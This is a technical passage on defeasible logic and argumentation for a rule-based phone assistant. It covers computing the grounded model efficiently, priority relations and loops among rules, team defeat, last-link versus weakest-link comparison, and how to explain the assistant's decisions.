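Computing the grounded model is efficient relative to the number of arguments, but that number can be enormous. For example, on a Tuesday work trip abroad, r2 and r8 each imply that the user is at work. Every argument that uses "at work" therefore has two versions, and the six arguments in the table become ten.

The growth is much faster if such alternatives follow one another. Each conclusion in a chain might need the previous one and either of two further facts, with a separate rule for each fact. Every step then doubles the number of arguments for the last conclusion. With 20 steps there are only 40 rules, but 2^20, or about a million, arguments. With 50 steps there are 100 rules and more than a thousand trillion arguments, too many for any program to list in a reasonable time.

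Michael solves this by storing the rules that appear in accepted arguments instead of the arguments themselves. He calls the context and these rules together the dual representation of the grounded model. He states in Theorem 4.1 that this representation loses no information, since the accepted arguments are exactly those that one can build from the context with these rules.

If somebody combines rules from several accepted arguments into a new argument that the program has never examined, the accepted arguments defend the new one too. Suppose something attacks the new argument on one of its rules. That rule also appears in an argument the program has accepted, so the same attack applies to that argument. Another accepted argument must therefore attack the attacker, which also defends the new argument.

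Theorem 4.2 states that a program can compute the accepted rules in time polynomial in the size of the rule base and the context. It also states that no algorithm can do so in less than linear time, which means roughly that a program cannot avoid reading its input. The proof describes a marking procedure:

1. Apply the rules to the facts repeatedly, ignoring conflicts, to obtain a graph of everything that might follow.
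2. Mark the facts.
3. Remove every literal that contradicts a marked one. Then remove every rule that no longer leads to a remaining literal from conditions within reach of the facts.
4. Mark each rule whose conditions all have marks and that has priority over every conflicting rule still in the graph. Mark its head too.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

For the spouse's call, with the original rules and without r9, the graph contains r1, r2, r4, r5, r6 and r7. The program marks the five facts, then r1, which nothing contradicts, and r7, which has priority over its only opponent, r4. Marking these rules also marks "not a day off" and "may interrupt".

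On the next pass, the program removes "may not interrupt" because it contradicts a marked literal. This also removes r4, which has lost its head, and r6, which has lost one of its conditions. The program then marks r2 and, on the pass after that, r5. It ends with r1, r2, r5 and r7, the rules that appear in the accepted arguments A1, A2, A4 and A6.

Every pass before the last marks or removes at least one item, so the number of passes cannot exceed the number of literals and rules by much. The procedure therefore stays fast even if the rules allow a million arguments. It also works when rules lead in a circle. Michael contrasts this with an earlier compact representation of arguments in a related approach.

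### How defeasible logic does it

Defeasible logic reaches conclusions without building whole arguments. Governatori and colleagues describe how it defeasibly establishes a literal whose opposite does not already follow from facts and strict rules. At least one rule for the literal must apply. The system must also counter every rule for the opposite, either by proving that one of that rule's conditions fails or by finding a stronger applicable rule for the literal.

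This gives the same answer for the spouse's call. Rule r7 applies, r3 fails because nothing shows that it is night, and r7 is stronger than r4. The assistant may therefore interrupt, and it can prove that the condition of r6 fails.

M. J. Maher showed in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that if the rules contain no variables, a program can compute all the conclusions in time proportional to the rule base's size. For most other logics with retractable conclusions, the best known methods can take exponential time.

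Maher's algorithm first rewrites the rule base without priorities or defeaters, which increases its size by at most a constant factor. Then, whenever it establishes a literal, it deletes that literal from the body of every rule. When it proves that a literal cannot be established, it deletes every rule with that literal in its body. A rule with an empty body supports its head, and the head becomes a conclusion once the algorithm has proved that no rule supports the opposite.

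In r2, for example, the algorithm deletes "9am to 5pm" because it is a fact, and deletes "not a day off" once r1 has established it. This leaves the body of r2 empty, and no rule concludes "not at work", so the user is at work. The computation is fast because the algorithm deletes each occurrence of a literal at most once, and links between the occurrences let it find them without searching.

A weakness of the standard logic is that a statement counts as failed only if its failure can be proved. Suppose a user says "if I'm busy, hold my calls" and later "if my calls are on hold, I'm busy". If nothing else establishes that the user is busy or that calls are on hold, it seems obvious that neither is true. But proving that "busy" fails requires first proving that "calls on hold" fails, which in turn requires proving that "busy" fails. Neither failure can be proved, so a rule that depends on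 "busy" can block an opposing conclusion indefinitely. Michael's method avoids this problem because no argument for "busy" can start from the facts.

### Rule bases with a billion facts

Proving that a conclusion fails also takes a lot of computation when rules contain variables, because the program has to check every way of filling in the variables that appear only in the body of a rule. Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* that with 100,000 names in the data and three such variables, proving a single failure can require checking 10^15 versions of one rule. Maher's linear algorithm does not easily extend to rules with variables or run on many computers in parallel.

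They therefore designed a logic that does not need these proofs. It works in three stages:

1. It collects everything that follows from facts and strict rules alone.
2. It collects everything that *might* hold, meaning any literal that some chain of rules supports, unless the opposite appeared in stage 1. It ignores priorities here.
3. It draws its final conclusions. It disregards an opposing rule if one of the rule's conditions is missing from stage 2, or if a stronger applicable rule overrides it.

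The program completes the list in stage 2, so in stage 3 it only has to check whether a condition is on the list. The time needed is still linear without variables, but exponential in the worst case with them. In theory, even the simpler version does not divide well between processors, but Maher and colleagues report that the method scaled to a billion facts in a real-world case study.

The drawback is that the list in stage 2 can contain conclusions that the rule base firmly rejects. In the version of the phone example with r9, stage 2 puts "disable ringing" on the list through r4 and r6 because it ignores priorities. In stage 3, the program considers whether to set the volume low. Rule r9 opposes this, its condition is on the list, and no rule overrides it, so the program abstains and leaves the volume as it was. Michael's method and ordinary defeasible logic both set the volume low, because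 they have already established that nothing justifies disabling the ringer.

Maher and colleagues prove that any fixed rule base written for the ordinary logic can be translated into one that gives the same conclusions in the new logic, but their proof does not show how to find the translation. They also prove that no translation is guaranteed to keep working after someone adds rules. This is a serious limitation for a machine that takes advice, because people will keep adding rules to it.

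*Approximating Defeasible Logics to Improve Scalability* (2021), also by Maher, proposes using the faster logic to assist the ordinary one instead of replacing it. It identifies conditions under which the two reach the same conclusions, and others under which the faster logic can safely draw some of the conclusions and leave the rest to the slower method.

A personal assistant is unlikely to need the scalable variants. Michael's marking procedure should be fast enough even with several hundred rules and a few hundred contacts, as long as the rules don't combine many variables. The scalable variants make more sense for an organisation that applies a fixed set of regulations to a very large database.

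### Whether an unresolved conflict spreads

For a small rule base, it matters more that reasonable systems can draw different conclusions from the same rules. One difference concerns what happens after a conflict that no priority resolves. García and Simari illustrate it by extending the example of Richard Nixon, the Quaker and Republican, with two rules about people who live in Chicago:

```
livesInChicago            ⇒ hasGun
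livesInChicago, pacifist  ⇒ ¬hasGun
quaker                    ⇒ pacifist
republican                ⇒ ¬pacifist
```

Suppose Nixon lives in Chicago, and the more specific rule about guns has priority over the general one. Nothing settles whether he is a pacifist. Does he have a gun?

Ordinary defeasible logic concludes that he does, because it cannot establish that he is a pacifist. The rule about pacifists therefore does not apply, and nothing opposes the general rule. The unresolved conflict blocks only the conclusions that depend on it. García and Simari's system also keeps the conflict from spreading.

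Under Michael's definitions, whether Nixon has a gun is undecided. The argument that he has no gun because he is a pacifist has an attacker, but the program never accepts that attacker, so it never rejects the pacifist argument. That argument can therefore still attack the argument that he has a gun. The scalable logic also reaches no conclusion, because "pacifist" is on its list of things that might hold.

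Blocking gives the user more answers, but some of them depend on treating an open question as settled. If Nixon turned out to be a pacifist, the conclusion about the gun would be wrong. Spreading avoids this, but one missing priority can leave the assistant unable to answer many other questions. The user may notice only that the phone no longer adjusts its volume, although the conflict lies several rules back.

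Suppose r2 and the rule about dentist's appointments conflict one Tuesday morning over whether the user is at work, and neither has priority. The user has also added a rule against low volume in noisy places, but r5 has priority over it. In a noisy waiting room, a system that blocks would keep the volume up because it has not established that the user is at work. A system that spreads would draw no conclusion about the volume and leave it unchanged. Spreading seems better when a wrong action would do more harm than no action, provided the assistant can point the user to the original conflict.

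### Whether rules can win as a team

Systems also differ when there are several rules on each side. Maher's example is the platypus:

```
r1:  monotreme  ⇒ mammal          r1 > r3
r2:  hasFur     ⇒ mammal          r2 > r4
r3:  laysEggs   ⇒ ¬mammal
r4:  hasBill    ⇒ ¬mammal
```

(These labels are unrelated to the phone rules.) A platypus meets all four conditions. Neither r1 nor r2 has priority over both opposing rules, but each opposing rule has lower priority than one of them. Defeasible logic allows different supporting rules to defeat different opposing rules, so it concludes that the platypus is a mammal. A system that requires a single rule to defeat every opposing rule draws no conclusion.

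Michael's method also abstains here. The argument from the bill and the "mammal" argument from being a monotreme attack each other, as do the argument from laying eggs and the "mammal" argument from fur. All four are under attack in round 1, so the program never accepts any of them.

Under team defeat, a team of rules wins only if it contains a stronger rule for each opposing rule. Weak reasons do not add up, so ten rules that are each weaker than r3 would still lose to it. This is close to how people argue, since they usually give each objection its own reply.

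Requiring a single winner can lead to *extra* conclusions in a system that blocks unresolved conflicts, even though it may look like the more cautious policy. Suppose we add a rule that animals with spurs are venomous and a higher-priority rule that mammals are not. With team defeat, the system concludes that the platypus is a mammal and therefore not venomous. Without team defeat, it cannot establish that the platypus is a mammal, so it applies the rule about spurs and concludes that the platypus is venomous. Male platypuses are venomous, but the system reaches this answer by accident. In the scalable logic, where open questions can still prevent later conclusions, Maher and colleagues prove that every conclusion reached without team defeat is also reached with it.

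Allowing team defeat makes no difference when every pair of conflicting rules has a clear winner and all the priorities fit into a single order from weakest to strongest, because the strongest applicable rule beats each of its opponents on its own. Machine coaching tends to produce this situation, since each correction takes priority over the older rules it contradicts. Team defeat matters when some of these priorities are missing, for example because the rules came from several people who never compared them.

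## Setting the priorities

In the phone example, the priority between r4 and r7 can determine whether a spouse's call gets through during a meeting. A program computes the conclusions quickly once it has the priorities, but someone has to supply them. Some combinations can leave the assistant with no answer or two contradictory ones.

Designers can guard against this by requiring the priority relation to be irreflexive, antisymmetric, limited to conflicting rules, acyclic, transitive or total. Each condition adds a requirement for the person who sets the priorities, and transitivity makes little sense in Michael's language.

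### Conditions on single pairs

Michael requires the first three, which a program can check by looking at two rules at a time.

A priority relation is irreflexive if no rule has priority over itself. A rule never contradicts its own conclusion, so a relation that ranks only conflicting rules meets this condition automatically. The condition matters more when software generates priorities from a general statement. For example, "a rule has priority over any rule that is not newer" would give every rule priority over itself.

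A priority relation is antisymmetric if no two rules each have priority over the other. Without this condition, the assistant can contradict itself. If r4 and r7 each had priority over the other, neither rule's argument could successfully attack the other's, and the assistant would accept both that it may interrupt and that it may not.

Antisymmetry is enough to prevent such contradictions in Michael's language. It ensures that when two rules contradict each other, at least one of the two attacks succeeds, and the grounded model never contains two arguments if one attacks the other. The condition is easy for the user to meet, but when the user reverses a priority, the system has to delete the old one instead of storing both.

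Limiting the priority relation to conflicting rules prevents a misunderstanding. Without the limit, a user could give r6 priority over r5 and believe that this settled the clash between disabling the ringer and setting its volume. That priority would have no effect, because the program uses priorities only when one rule's conclusion negates another's. The limit also saves work, because the eight phone rules form 28 pairs and only two of these conflict (r7 with r3 and r7 with r4). But it prevents users from recording that one rule is generally more reliable than another on a different subject.

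### A loop of four rules

A relation can meet all three conditions and still cause trouble:

```
r1:  a ⇒ p         r1 > r2
r2:  b ⇒ ¬p        r2 > r3
r3:  c ⇒ p         r3 > r4
r4:  d ⇒ ¬p        r4 > r1
```

These labels are again unrelated to the phone rules. Such priorities could easily arise on a phone. Let p mean that the assistant may interrupt, and let the four conditions be that the user's mother is calling, that the user is in a meeting, that the boss is calling, and that it is after 8pm. The user has chosen a clear winner for each of the four conflicting pairs: the mother may interrupt a meeting, the boss can wait until a meeting is over, the boss may call in the evening, and the mother may not call in the evening because she likes a long chat.

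Now suppose the mother becomes the boss of the firm. She calls during an evening meeting, so a, b, c and d all hold. The arguments from r1, r2, r3 and r4 form a cycle in which each attacks the next and the last attacks the first. The program can begin only with arguments that nothing attacks, and here those are just the plain facts. It therefore neither accepts nor rejects any of the four arguments, and the assistant abstains on whether it may interrupt.

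If she calls during a morning meeting instead, only a, b and c hold. Nothing attacks the argument from r1, so the program accepts it and rejects the argument from r2. This removes the only attacker of the argument from r3, so the program accepts that one too. The assistant concludes p. The same method gives an answer for every other combination:

| Conditions that hold | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| a; c; a and c; a and b; c and d; a, b and c; a, c and d | p |
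| b; d; b and d; b and c; a and d; b, c and d; a, b and d | not p |
| a, b, c and d | none |

The assistant answers in 14 of the 15 cases, so a user could live with the loop for years without noticing it.

In Michael's system a loop can only lead to abstention, but in defeasible logic the same loop would lead to a contradiction. This is one reason for Governatori and colleagues to require an acyclic priority relation, meaning one without loops. Their logic allows team defeat, so when all four conditions hold, r1 defeats r2 and r3 defeats r4, which establishes p. But r2 also defeats r3 and r4 defeats r1, which establishes the opposite.

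A program can easily find a loop that a person considering one pair of rules at a time will not see. Before recording that r4 has priority over r1, the program follows the existing priorities downwards from r1. If it reaches r4, the new priority would create a loop, and the program can show the user the rules involved.

The search for loops is small when the priority relation covers only conflicting rules. Each step in a loop then goes from a rule for p to a rule against p, or the reverse, so the program can check the rules about each statement separately. This alternation also means that every loop has an even number of rules, and at least four because antisymmetry excludes loops of two.

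### Transitive and total relations

A priority relation limited to conflicting rules is not transitive if it gives one rule priority over a second and the second priority over a third, although people might expect the first to have priority over the third as well. In the example, r1 has priority over r2 and r2 over r3, but r1 and r3 both conclude p. They don't conflict, so the relation cannot contain a priority between them. The same happens with any two successive priorities, because the first and third rules always agree.

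A designer can get most of the benefit by applying the idea to chains of three priorities. If r1 has priority over r2, r2 over r3, and r3 over r4, then r1 must have priority over r4, with which it conflicts. Together with antisymmetry, this rule excludes the loop of four, and applying it repeatedly excludes longer loops. The system can also infer the priority of r1 over r4 itself, which saves the user some questions.

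A priority relation is total if one rule in every conflicting pair outranks the other. If the relation is not total, the assistant abstains when two unranked rules conflict, as in Nixon's case. Ranking every pair can be a lot of work for the user, since ten rules for a statement and ten against it form 100 conflicting pairs. The user could instead list all 20 rules from strongest to weakest. Michael's learning theorem assumes that such an order of all the rules exists.

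A total relation doesn't guarantee an answer either. The loop of four ranks every conflicting pair and still leaves one case open. If the relation is both total and acyclic, the assistant reaches a conclusion whenever at least one rule applies, but only as long as no rule uses another's conclusion. Chains can bring the problem back:

```
work_hours       ⇒  at_work
at_work          ⇒  not on_holiday
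leave_in_diary   ⇒  on_holiday
on_holiday       ⇒  not at_work
```

Suppose that the rule "at work, so not on holiday" has priority over the diary rule, and that "on holiday, so not at work" has priority over the rule about working hours. On a Tuesday morning with leave in the diary, the assistant can argue from the working hours that the user is at work and so not on holiday, or from the diary that the user is on holiday and so not at work. Each argument attacks the other's first step, so the assistant abstains on both questions, even though each conflicting pair of rules has a winner and the priorities contain no loop.

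Giving the diary rule priority over "at work, so not on holiday" solves this, and the assistant then concludes that the user is on holiday and not at work. Each of the original priorities looked reasonable on its own, but together they let a guess based on the clock override a diary entry. One can see this mistake only by following the chains of rules.

### New rules on top

Machine coaching avoids priority loops unless somebody intervenes. In Michael's procedure, each new rule receives priority over every existing rule that it contradicts, so the user never has to think about priorities. No other rule has priority over the new rule when it arrives, so no path of priorities can lead back to it. Adding a rule therefore cannot create a loop, and neither can deleting one.

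This guarantee can fail once users edit single pairs by hand. Suppose the user gave the four pieces of advice about interruptions in this order: no calls after 8pm, the boss may call, no calls in meetings, the mother may call. The system gives the boss rule priority over the evening rule, the meeting rule priority over the boss rule, and the mother rule priority over both the meeting and evening rules. If the user then reverses one pair in the settings, so that the evening rule has priority over the mother rule, the edit creates the loop above.

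Reversing the priority between two rules creates a loop only if the rule that used to win still has priority over the other through intermediate rules. In this case, the mother rule still had priority over the evening rule through the meeting rule and then the boss rule. The user could have put the meeting rule above the mother rule without creating a loop.

The user could also delete the evening rule and enter it again. It would then be the newest rule and have priority over both the mother rule and the boss rule. This would avoid a loop, but the boss could no longer call in the evening either.

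A better option is to leave the priorities alone and add the narrower rule "if my mother calls after 8pm, you may not interrupt". The system gives this rule the highest priority, as usual. It affects only the mother's evening calls, and it also settles the case in which she is the boss and calls during an evening meeting. This makes the rule base one rule longer, but an interface for ordinary users should probably offer this kind of correction instead of direct control over pairs of rules.

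### Where priorities come from

Ranking rules by recency suits corrections, but it sometimes gives the wrong result. Suppose that months after adding r7 the user says, "Don't let anyone interrupt me after midnight." The new rule overrides r7, so the spouse can no longer get through after midnight. The user may have meant this or may have forgotten the earlier exception.

Giving priority to the more specific rule protects exceptions from later general advice. In the simplest version, one rule is more specific than another if it has all the other's conditions and at least one more. These priorities cannot form a loop, because a rule in the loop would need more conditions than itself. However, they leave many conflicts undecided. Rule r7 requires a call from number S, and r4 requires that the user is at work and in a meeting. Neither set of conditions contains the other, so specificity alone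 would not have let the spouse's call win.

Priorities can also come from outside the rules. Modgil mentions the reliability of a source, the certainty of the statements in an argument, and the values that different options promote. A user who cares more about family than about concentration could rank every rule that serves family above those that serve concentration. When several people advise the same machine, priorities can also depend on their authority, but ranking people raises separate questions that belong with settling disagreements.

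Lawyers rank conflicting norms by recency, specificity and authority, and these principles can clash. Governatori and colleagues give the example of Charlie, an immigrant living in Italy who has an Italian parent and applies to join the Italian army under Law 91 of 1992. The army rejects him under Article 51 of the Constitution, which has higher authority. His lawyer replies that Law 91 should prevail because it explicitly covers foreigners who join the army to obtain citizenship. Both sides agree on the facts and on what the two norms mean, and disagree only about which norm has priority.

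Governatori and colleagues chose this setting because a citizen in court usually cannot change the law or the facts but can argue about which norm prevails. They prove that the general problem of changing a conclusion through the priorities alone is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Computing conclusions from given priorities is easy by comparison.

The difference comes from the number of possible priority relations. Each conflicting pair has three settings, since either rule may have priority or neither. The phone's two conflicting pairs allow nine combinations, which a program can try in an instant, but twenty pairs allow about 3.5 billion. Changing priorities also cannot produce a conclusion that no rule supports. On the work trip abroad, for example, the assistant needed r8 because it could not have concluded from any change in priorities that the user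 was at work.

### Rules that generate priorities

In a large system, nobody can rank every pair of rules by hand. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which people write general preference rules and a program derives the priorities from them. The method ranks conflicting facts in a database instead of conflicting rules, but it has the same problem with loops in the priorities.

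Their example is a university database that lists one person as a clerical worker (an entry from 2013), an associate professor (2014) and a full professor (2025). Nobody can be both kinds of professor at once, or belong to both the faculty and the administration. They write three preference rules:

- Prefer a newer fact to an older one.
- Prefer "full professor" to "associate professor", because associate professors get promoted.
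- If the database has no record of a person teaching, prefer the entry that places the person in the administration to the one that places them in the faculty.

The program derives from these that "full professor" has priority over both older entries, and "associate professor" over "clerical worker". The third rule does not apply to this person, who teaches a course, but it applies to a second person, whom the database lists as both an administrator and an associate professor with no teaching. The first person also has an undated entry as an administrator, which stays without a priority because the date rule cannot rank it.

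People who write preference rules don't have to check which facts conflict, because the program keeps a preference between two facts only if they appear together in a conflict. Bienvenu and colleagues define a conflict as a minimal set of facts that cannot all be true. A phone assistant could use the same technique for its rules, with statements such as "the user's advice has priority over installed rules" and "newer advice has priority over older advice".

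Loops appear when people mix criteria. Suppose one preference rule favours newer facts and another favours facts from more trusted sources. If a newer fact from a poor source conflicts with an older fact from a good one, each receives priority over the other. Jean explains in the summary *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* that users could avoid this only by writing more complicated rules that cover combinations of the criteria. Such rules would be much harder to write and understand.

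### Predicting loops

It would help to know before any data arrive whether a set of preference rules can ever produce a loop. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can tell for every set of rules in their full language. Their proof uses rules that prefer every fact to every other fact whenever an arbitrary logical formula is true. These rules can produce a loop exactly when some finite database makes the formula true, and logicians have long known that no algorithm can decide that for all formulas.

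The problem becomes solvable in a simpler language. A rule's conditions may require that certain facts are present or that two things differ, but they may not contain "not" or refer to the hierarchy of categories. Each conflict must also involve at most two facts. Under these restrictions, Bienvenu and colleagues show how to shorten any long loop by cutting out a section and renaming some of the individuals in it. A program therefore only has to consider sequences of up to p · (2m)^m + 2 facts, where p is the number of predicates (such as "teaches") and m is the largest number of things that one predicate relates. For ten predicates that each relate two things, the limit is 162 facts.

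Even then the problem is in coNP. A loop is quick to verify once found, but showing that none exists may take a very long search. Some sets of rules are obviously safe. For example, the rule that prefers full to associate professors can never produce a loop, because it never prefers an associate professor to anything. The date rule is safe if every fact has exactly one date, but the general check does not yet account for such guarantees about the data.

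### Removing loops

Since loops are hard to exclude in advance, Bienvenu and colleagues recommend letting people state whatever preferences they like and removing the loops afterwards. Users can sort their preference rules into levels of importance, and the program tries to keep priorities from the more important levels. It can use any of four methods:

- *Going up* starts with the most important level and adds one whole level at a time. It stops at the first level that would create a loop and discards that level and everything below it.
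- *Going down* starts with all the priorities. Beginning at the least important level, it removes the priorities that are part of a loop, and it continues upwards until no loops remain.
- *Refined going up* also starts at the top, but within each level it leaves out only the priorities that would be part of a loop.
- *Grounded* resembles the rounds of the grounded model. It accepts a priority if every loop through it contains either a less important priority or another one that contradicts those already accepted.

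The last two methods can give different results. Suppose the most important level places fact A over B and B over C, while the next level places A over C and also C over A. Refined going up keeps only the two priorities from the first level, because the other two are each part of a loop. The grounded method also keeps A over C, because the only priority that opposes it contradicts the first level. In other cases, refined going up keeps more than the grounded method. Going down always keeps at least as much as going up, and refined going up and the grounded method each keep at least as much as going down.

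If all the priorities in the loop of four interruption rules have the same level, every one of these methods discards all of them. The assistant then answers only when the rules that apply agree, which happens in 6 of the 15 cases. It answered 14 with the loop in place. Automatic removal can therefore be worse than leaving the loop alone in Michael's system, where a loop causes abstention and never a contradiction. Telling the user about the loop seems better still, because the user can add a rule for the one case the loop leaves unanswered.

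In a database with thousands of loops, nobody can be asked about each one, so removing them automatically makes more sense. Bienvenu and colleagues tested their methods on an artificial university benchmark with 75,000 to 2 million facts, 3% to 46% of which were involved in conflicts. They gave each fact a random date and source, and each source a reliability from 0 to 3. Four preference rules favoured newer facts, more reliable sources, full professors over associate professors, and associate professors over graduate students.

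The table gives the number of priorities for the smallest dataset and for a version of similar size with more conflicts. With three levels, the rules about academic positions came first, then reliability, then dates.

| | Smallest dataset, three levels | Smallest dataset, one level | More conflicts, three levels | More conflicts, one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing loops | 7,068 | 5,633 | 27,927 | 22,634 |
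| Going up | 3,041 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Going down | 3,644 | 1,510 | 14,402 | 6,082 |
| Grounded | 3,703 | 1,510 | 14,808 | 6,082 |

Going up often kept almost nothing, because a single loop is enough to discard a whole level. Going down and the grounded method never differed by more than 5%, and going down was significantly faster. Refined going up failed even on the smallest dataset because it exceeded the solver's capacity. Bienvenu and colleagues conclude that going down may work well in practice.

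In the smallest dataset, the grounded method ranked 92% of the 4,032 pairs of conflicting facts with three levels and about 37% with one. So it seems worth asking people which of their criteria matters more, a question they can answer once for the whole database.

Finding the conflicts sometimes took much longer than ranking them. It took more than 45 hours for the largest dataset, because the benchmark included conflicts among ten facts at a time. When conflicts involved at most two facts, as they always do between rules in Michael's language, finding them took at most 42 seconds.

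The experiments measured running times and numbers of priorities, but not whether people would agree with the priorities that remained. Random dates and sources produce many more clashes between the two criteria than a database whose best sources are also the most up to date.

If a designer wants a transitive relation, Bienvenu and colleagues advise removing loops before adding the implied priorities. In the loop of four, r2 has priority over r3, r3 over r4 and r4 over r1, so adding the implied priorities first would give r2 priority over r1, although r1 already has priority over r2. The same would happen to the other three adjacent pairs. Under Michael's definitions, every attack between the four arguments would then fail, and the assistant would accept both p and its opposite instead of abstaining.

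### Comparing chains

So far each comparison has involved two rules, but arguments often contain several. Michael compares only the attacker's last rule, an approach called last link. The alternative, called weakest link, judges a chain by its weakest rule.

Suppose the phone has these three rules, from weakest to strongest:

1. If the phone has not moved for an hour, the user is asleep.
2. If a family member calls, the assistant may interrupt.
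3. If the user is asleep, the assistant may not interrupt.

The phone has been lying on a desk for an hour when the user's sister calls. Under last link, the rule about sleeping users has priority over the rule about family, so the phone stays silent. Under weakest link, the argument for silence is only as strong as the guess that a motionless phone means a sleeping user. That guess is weaker than the family rule, so the phone rings.

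Weakest link gives the better answer here because the doubt is about a fact. The user gave the third rule a high priority for times when they really are asleep, and last link applies that priority even when the system has only a poor guess that they are. But weakest link has to compare the rule behind that guess with the family rule, and these two rules don't conflict. The priority relation therefore has to cover more than conflicting rules, and the user would have to judge whether a rule about motionless phones is stronger than a rule about relatives. With last link, the user only has to decide whether family calls should get through when they are asleep, which is a much more natural question.

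Developers who use last link can still allow for weak guesses. They could have the first rule conclude "possibly asleep" instead of "asleep", then add a rule against interrupting a user who is possibly asleep and give it lower priority than the family rule. This requires extra rules, but developers still set priorities only between rules that conflict.

### The order puzzle

The two methods also give different results for orders. In the order puzzle, a standard example from the literature on prioritised norms, three officers give a soldier instructions for the winter. The captain orders the soldier to turn the heating on. The major, who outranks the captain, orders the soldier to keep the window shut. The colonel, who outranks both, orders the soldier to keep the window open whenever the heating is on.

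Under last link, the soldier turns the heating on and opens the window, because nobody has forbidden the heating and the colonel's order has priority over the major's. Under weakest link, the argument for opening the window depends on the captain's order, which ranks below the major's, so the soldier turns the heating on but keeps the window shut. This disobeys the colonel, the most senior officer.

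A third possibility is to leave the heating off and the window shut. This disobeys only the captain, and the colonel's order never comes into force. If the aim is to respect the highest-ranking orders, this seems the best choice. Neither method produces this result, because no rule gives a reason against the heating. To get it in Michael's language, somebody would have to add a rule such as "if the window must stay shut, keep the heating off", give it priority over the captain's order, and place the major's order above the colonel's.

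The puzzle arises because the soldier can choose whether to turn on the heating. In most of the phone assistant's chains, the earlier conclusions describe the situation, for example that the user is at work, and the assistant cannot make the user leave work to avoid a conflict. Last link is less convincing when one action triggers instructions about another. Developers should check such chains by hand, especially if the first action rests on a low-priority rule.

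### Consistency with strict rules

Strict rules create a further difficulty, because conclusions that seem compatible can lead to a contradiction. In 2007 Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed three conditions that a system with strict and defeasible rules should meet:

- Direct consistency: the system never accepts both a statement and its negation.
- Closure: if accepted conclusions lead to another statement through strict rules, the system accepts that statement too.
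- Indirect consistency: the accepted conclusions never lead to a contradiction through strict rules.

A system that meets the first two conditions also meets the third, because if it accepts everything that follows from its conclusions and never accepts a contradiction, no contradiction can follow from them.

The clash between r5 and r6 shows how a system can fail. Suppose the developers add the two rules about sound as strict rules, so that low volume always means sound and disabled ringing always means silence. A simple system may accept both instructions but draw no conclusion about whether the phone makes a sound. It passes the first test because it never accepts a direct contradiction. But it fails the second because it does not accept what follows from its own conclusions, and it fails the third because those conclusions imply both sound and silence.

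One remedy is to add the reversed form of every strict rule. The reverse of "a phone with its volume set low makes a sound" is "a phone that makes no sound does not have its volume set low". The argument for disabling ringing can then continue from "the phone makes no sound" to "the volume is not low", which contradicts r5. Likewise, the argument from r5 can continue to "ringing is not disabled", which contradicts r6. If r6 has priority over r5, the assistant disables ringing and leaves the volume alone. If neither has priority, it abstains on both instructions.

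In Michael's language all rules are defeasible, so closure holds automatically and antisymmetry is enough for the other two conditions. With strict rules, the priority relation must also cover pairs like r5 and r6, whose conclusions do not directly negate each other. Each strict rule that links two subjects can therefore create new conflicts, and somebody has to rank the conflicting rules.

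## Stating the reasons for a decision

The rules and priorities that determine whether the phone rings also supply the reasons the assistant can give. A user might ask why it did something, why it did not do something else, why it reached no conclusion, or what would have made a difference. The program finds each answer in a different part of its computation:

| Question | Where the program looks | What the assistant could say |
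|---|---|---|
| Why did you disable ringing? (A colleague called during the Tuesday meeting.) | the accepted argument | "A call came in, and I may not interrupt you, because you were at work and in a meeting." |
| Why didn't you disable ringing? (The spouse called during the same meeting.) | the defeated argument and the rule that beat it | "Normally I may not interrupt you in a meeting at work, but your rule about your spouse's calls takes priority." |
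| Why wasn't the volume lower? (It was a Saturday work trip, before the user added r8.) | the condition that no rule established | "I lower the volume when you are at work, and I could not conclude that you were." |
| Do you think I'm at work? (The user has a dentist's appointment on a Tuesday.) | two conflicting rules with no priority | "The day and time suggest that you are, your appointment suggests that you aren't, and I don't know which rule should win." |
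| What would have made the phone ring for my colleague? | the same computation with different facts | "It would have rung if you had not been in a meeting." |

### The argument and its defence

In the simplest case, the colleague's call, the program has accepted one argument for "disable ringing". The argument uses r1, r2, r4 and r6, and the program can turn those rules into sentences. Michael's assistant states all of them except r6, presumably because it is obvious why a phone that may not interrupt would stop ringing.

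An argument alone does not explain why competing arguments were rejected. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* therefore extends the explanation to include the arguments that defend the conclusion against competing ones. Borg and Bex (2021) define this defence exactly in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*. They explain an accepted argument by listing the arguments that defend it, and a rejected one by listing the attackers that no accepted argument defeats. To answer "why P rather than Q?", they give only the arguments that appear in both lists, which are those that both defend P and defeat Q.

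One example is an adjusted version of a system that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent web shops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and an investigation of a shop with a suspicious web address normally leads to the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent. If the customer retracts the complaint, it no longer leads to an investigation, unless the police know the shop's owner. If the shop appears in the chamber of commerce's register, the investigation no longer leads to a conclusion of fraud, unless the registration was recently retracted.

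Suppose all these facts hold and the system labels the shop fraudulent. The full defence is that the police know the owner and the registration has ended. If an officer asks why the retracted complaint did not stop the investigation, the answer is only that the police know the owner. This answer is only slightly shorter than the full defence, but the difference would matter in a system with dozens of exceptions.

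The defence leaves out the complaint and the suspicious address because they are part of the argument itself. An officer who has read the file may not need them, but a newcomer would find the answer baffling without them.

Borg and Bex also leave priorities out of their account. If the user does not name the alternative, their method looks for it among the arguments that directly attack the accepted one. In the spouse's case, nothing attacks the argument that the assistant may interrupt, because r7 has priority over r4. The method would therefore find no alternative, even though the user had silence in meetings in mind. The assistant should instead search for any applicable rule with the opposite conclusion, including rules that a higher-priority rule overrides.

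It also has to find the step where the rival argument failed. The argument for "disable ringing" failed at r4, one step before its conclusion. No rule contradicts the conclusion itself, so an answer that mentioned only r6 would not help the user.

### When there is no conclusion

An abstention is harder to explain because there may be no argument to show. Defeasible logic has an advantage here because it can prove that a conclusion fails. *Representation results for defeasible logic* describes three ways to do this: no rule for the conclusion can apply, facts and strict rules establish the opposite, or a rule for the opposite applies and no possibly applicable rule for the conclusion is superior to it. *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* points out that such a proof is constructive and explores every way of deriving the conclusion. The system can show the user the steps of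 this proof. If rules depend on each other in a circle, however, the logic may have no proof either way.

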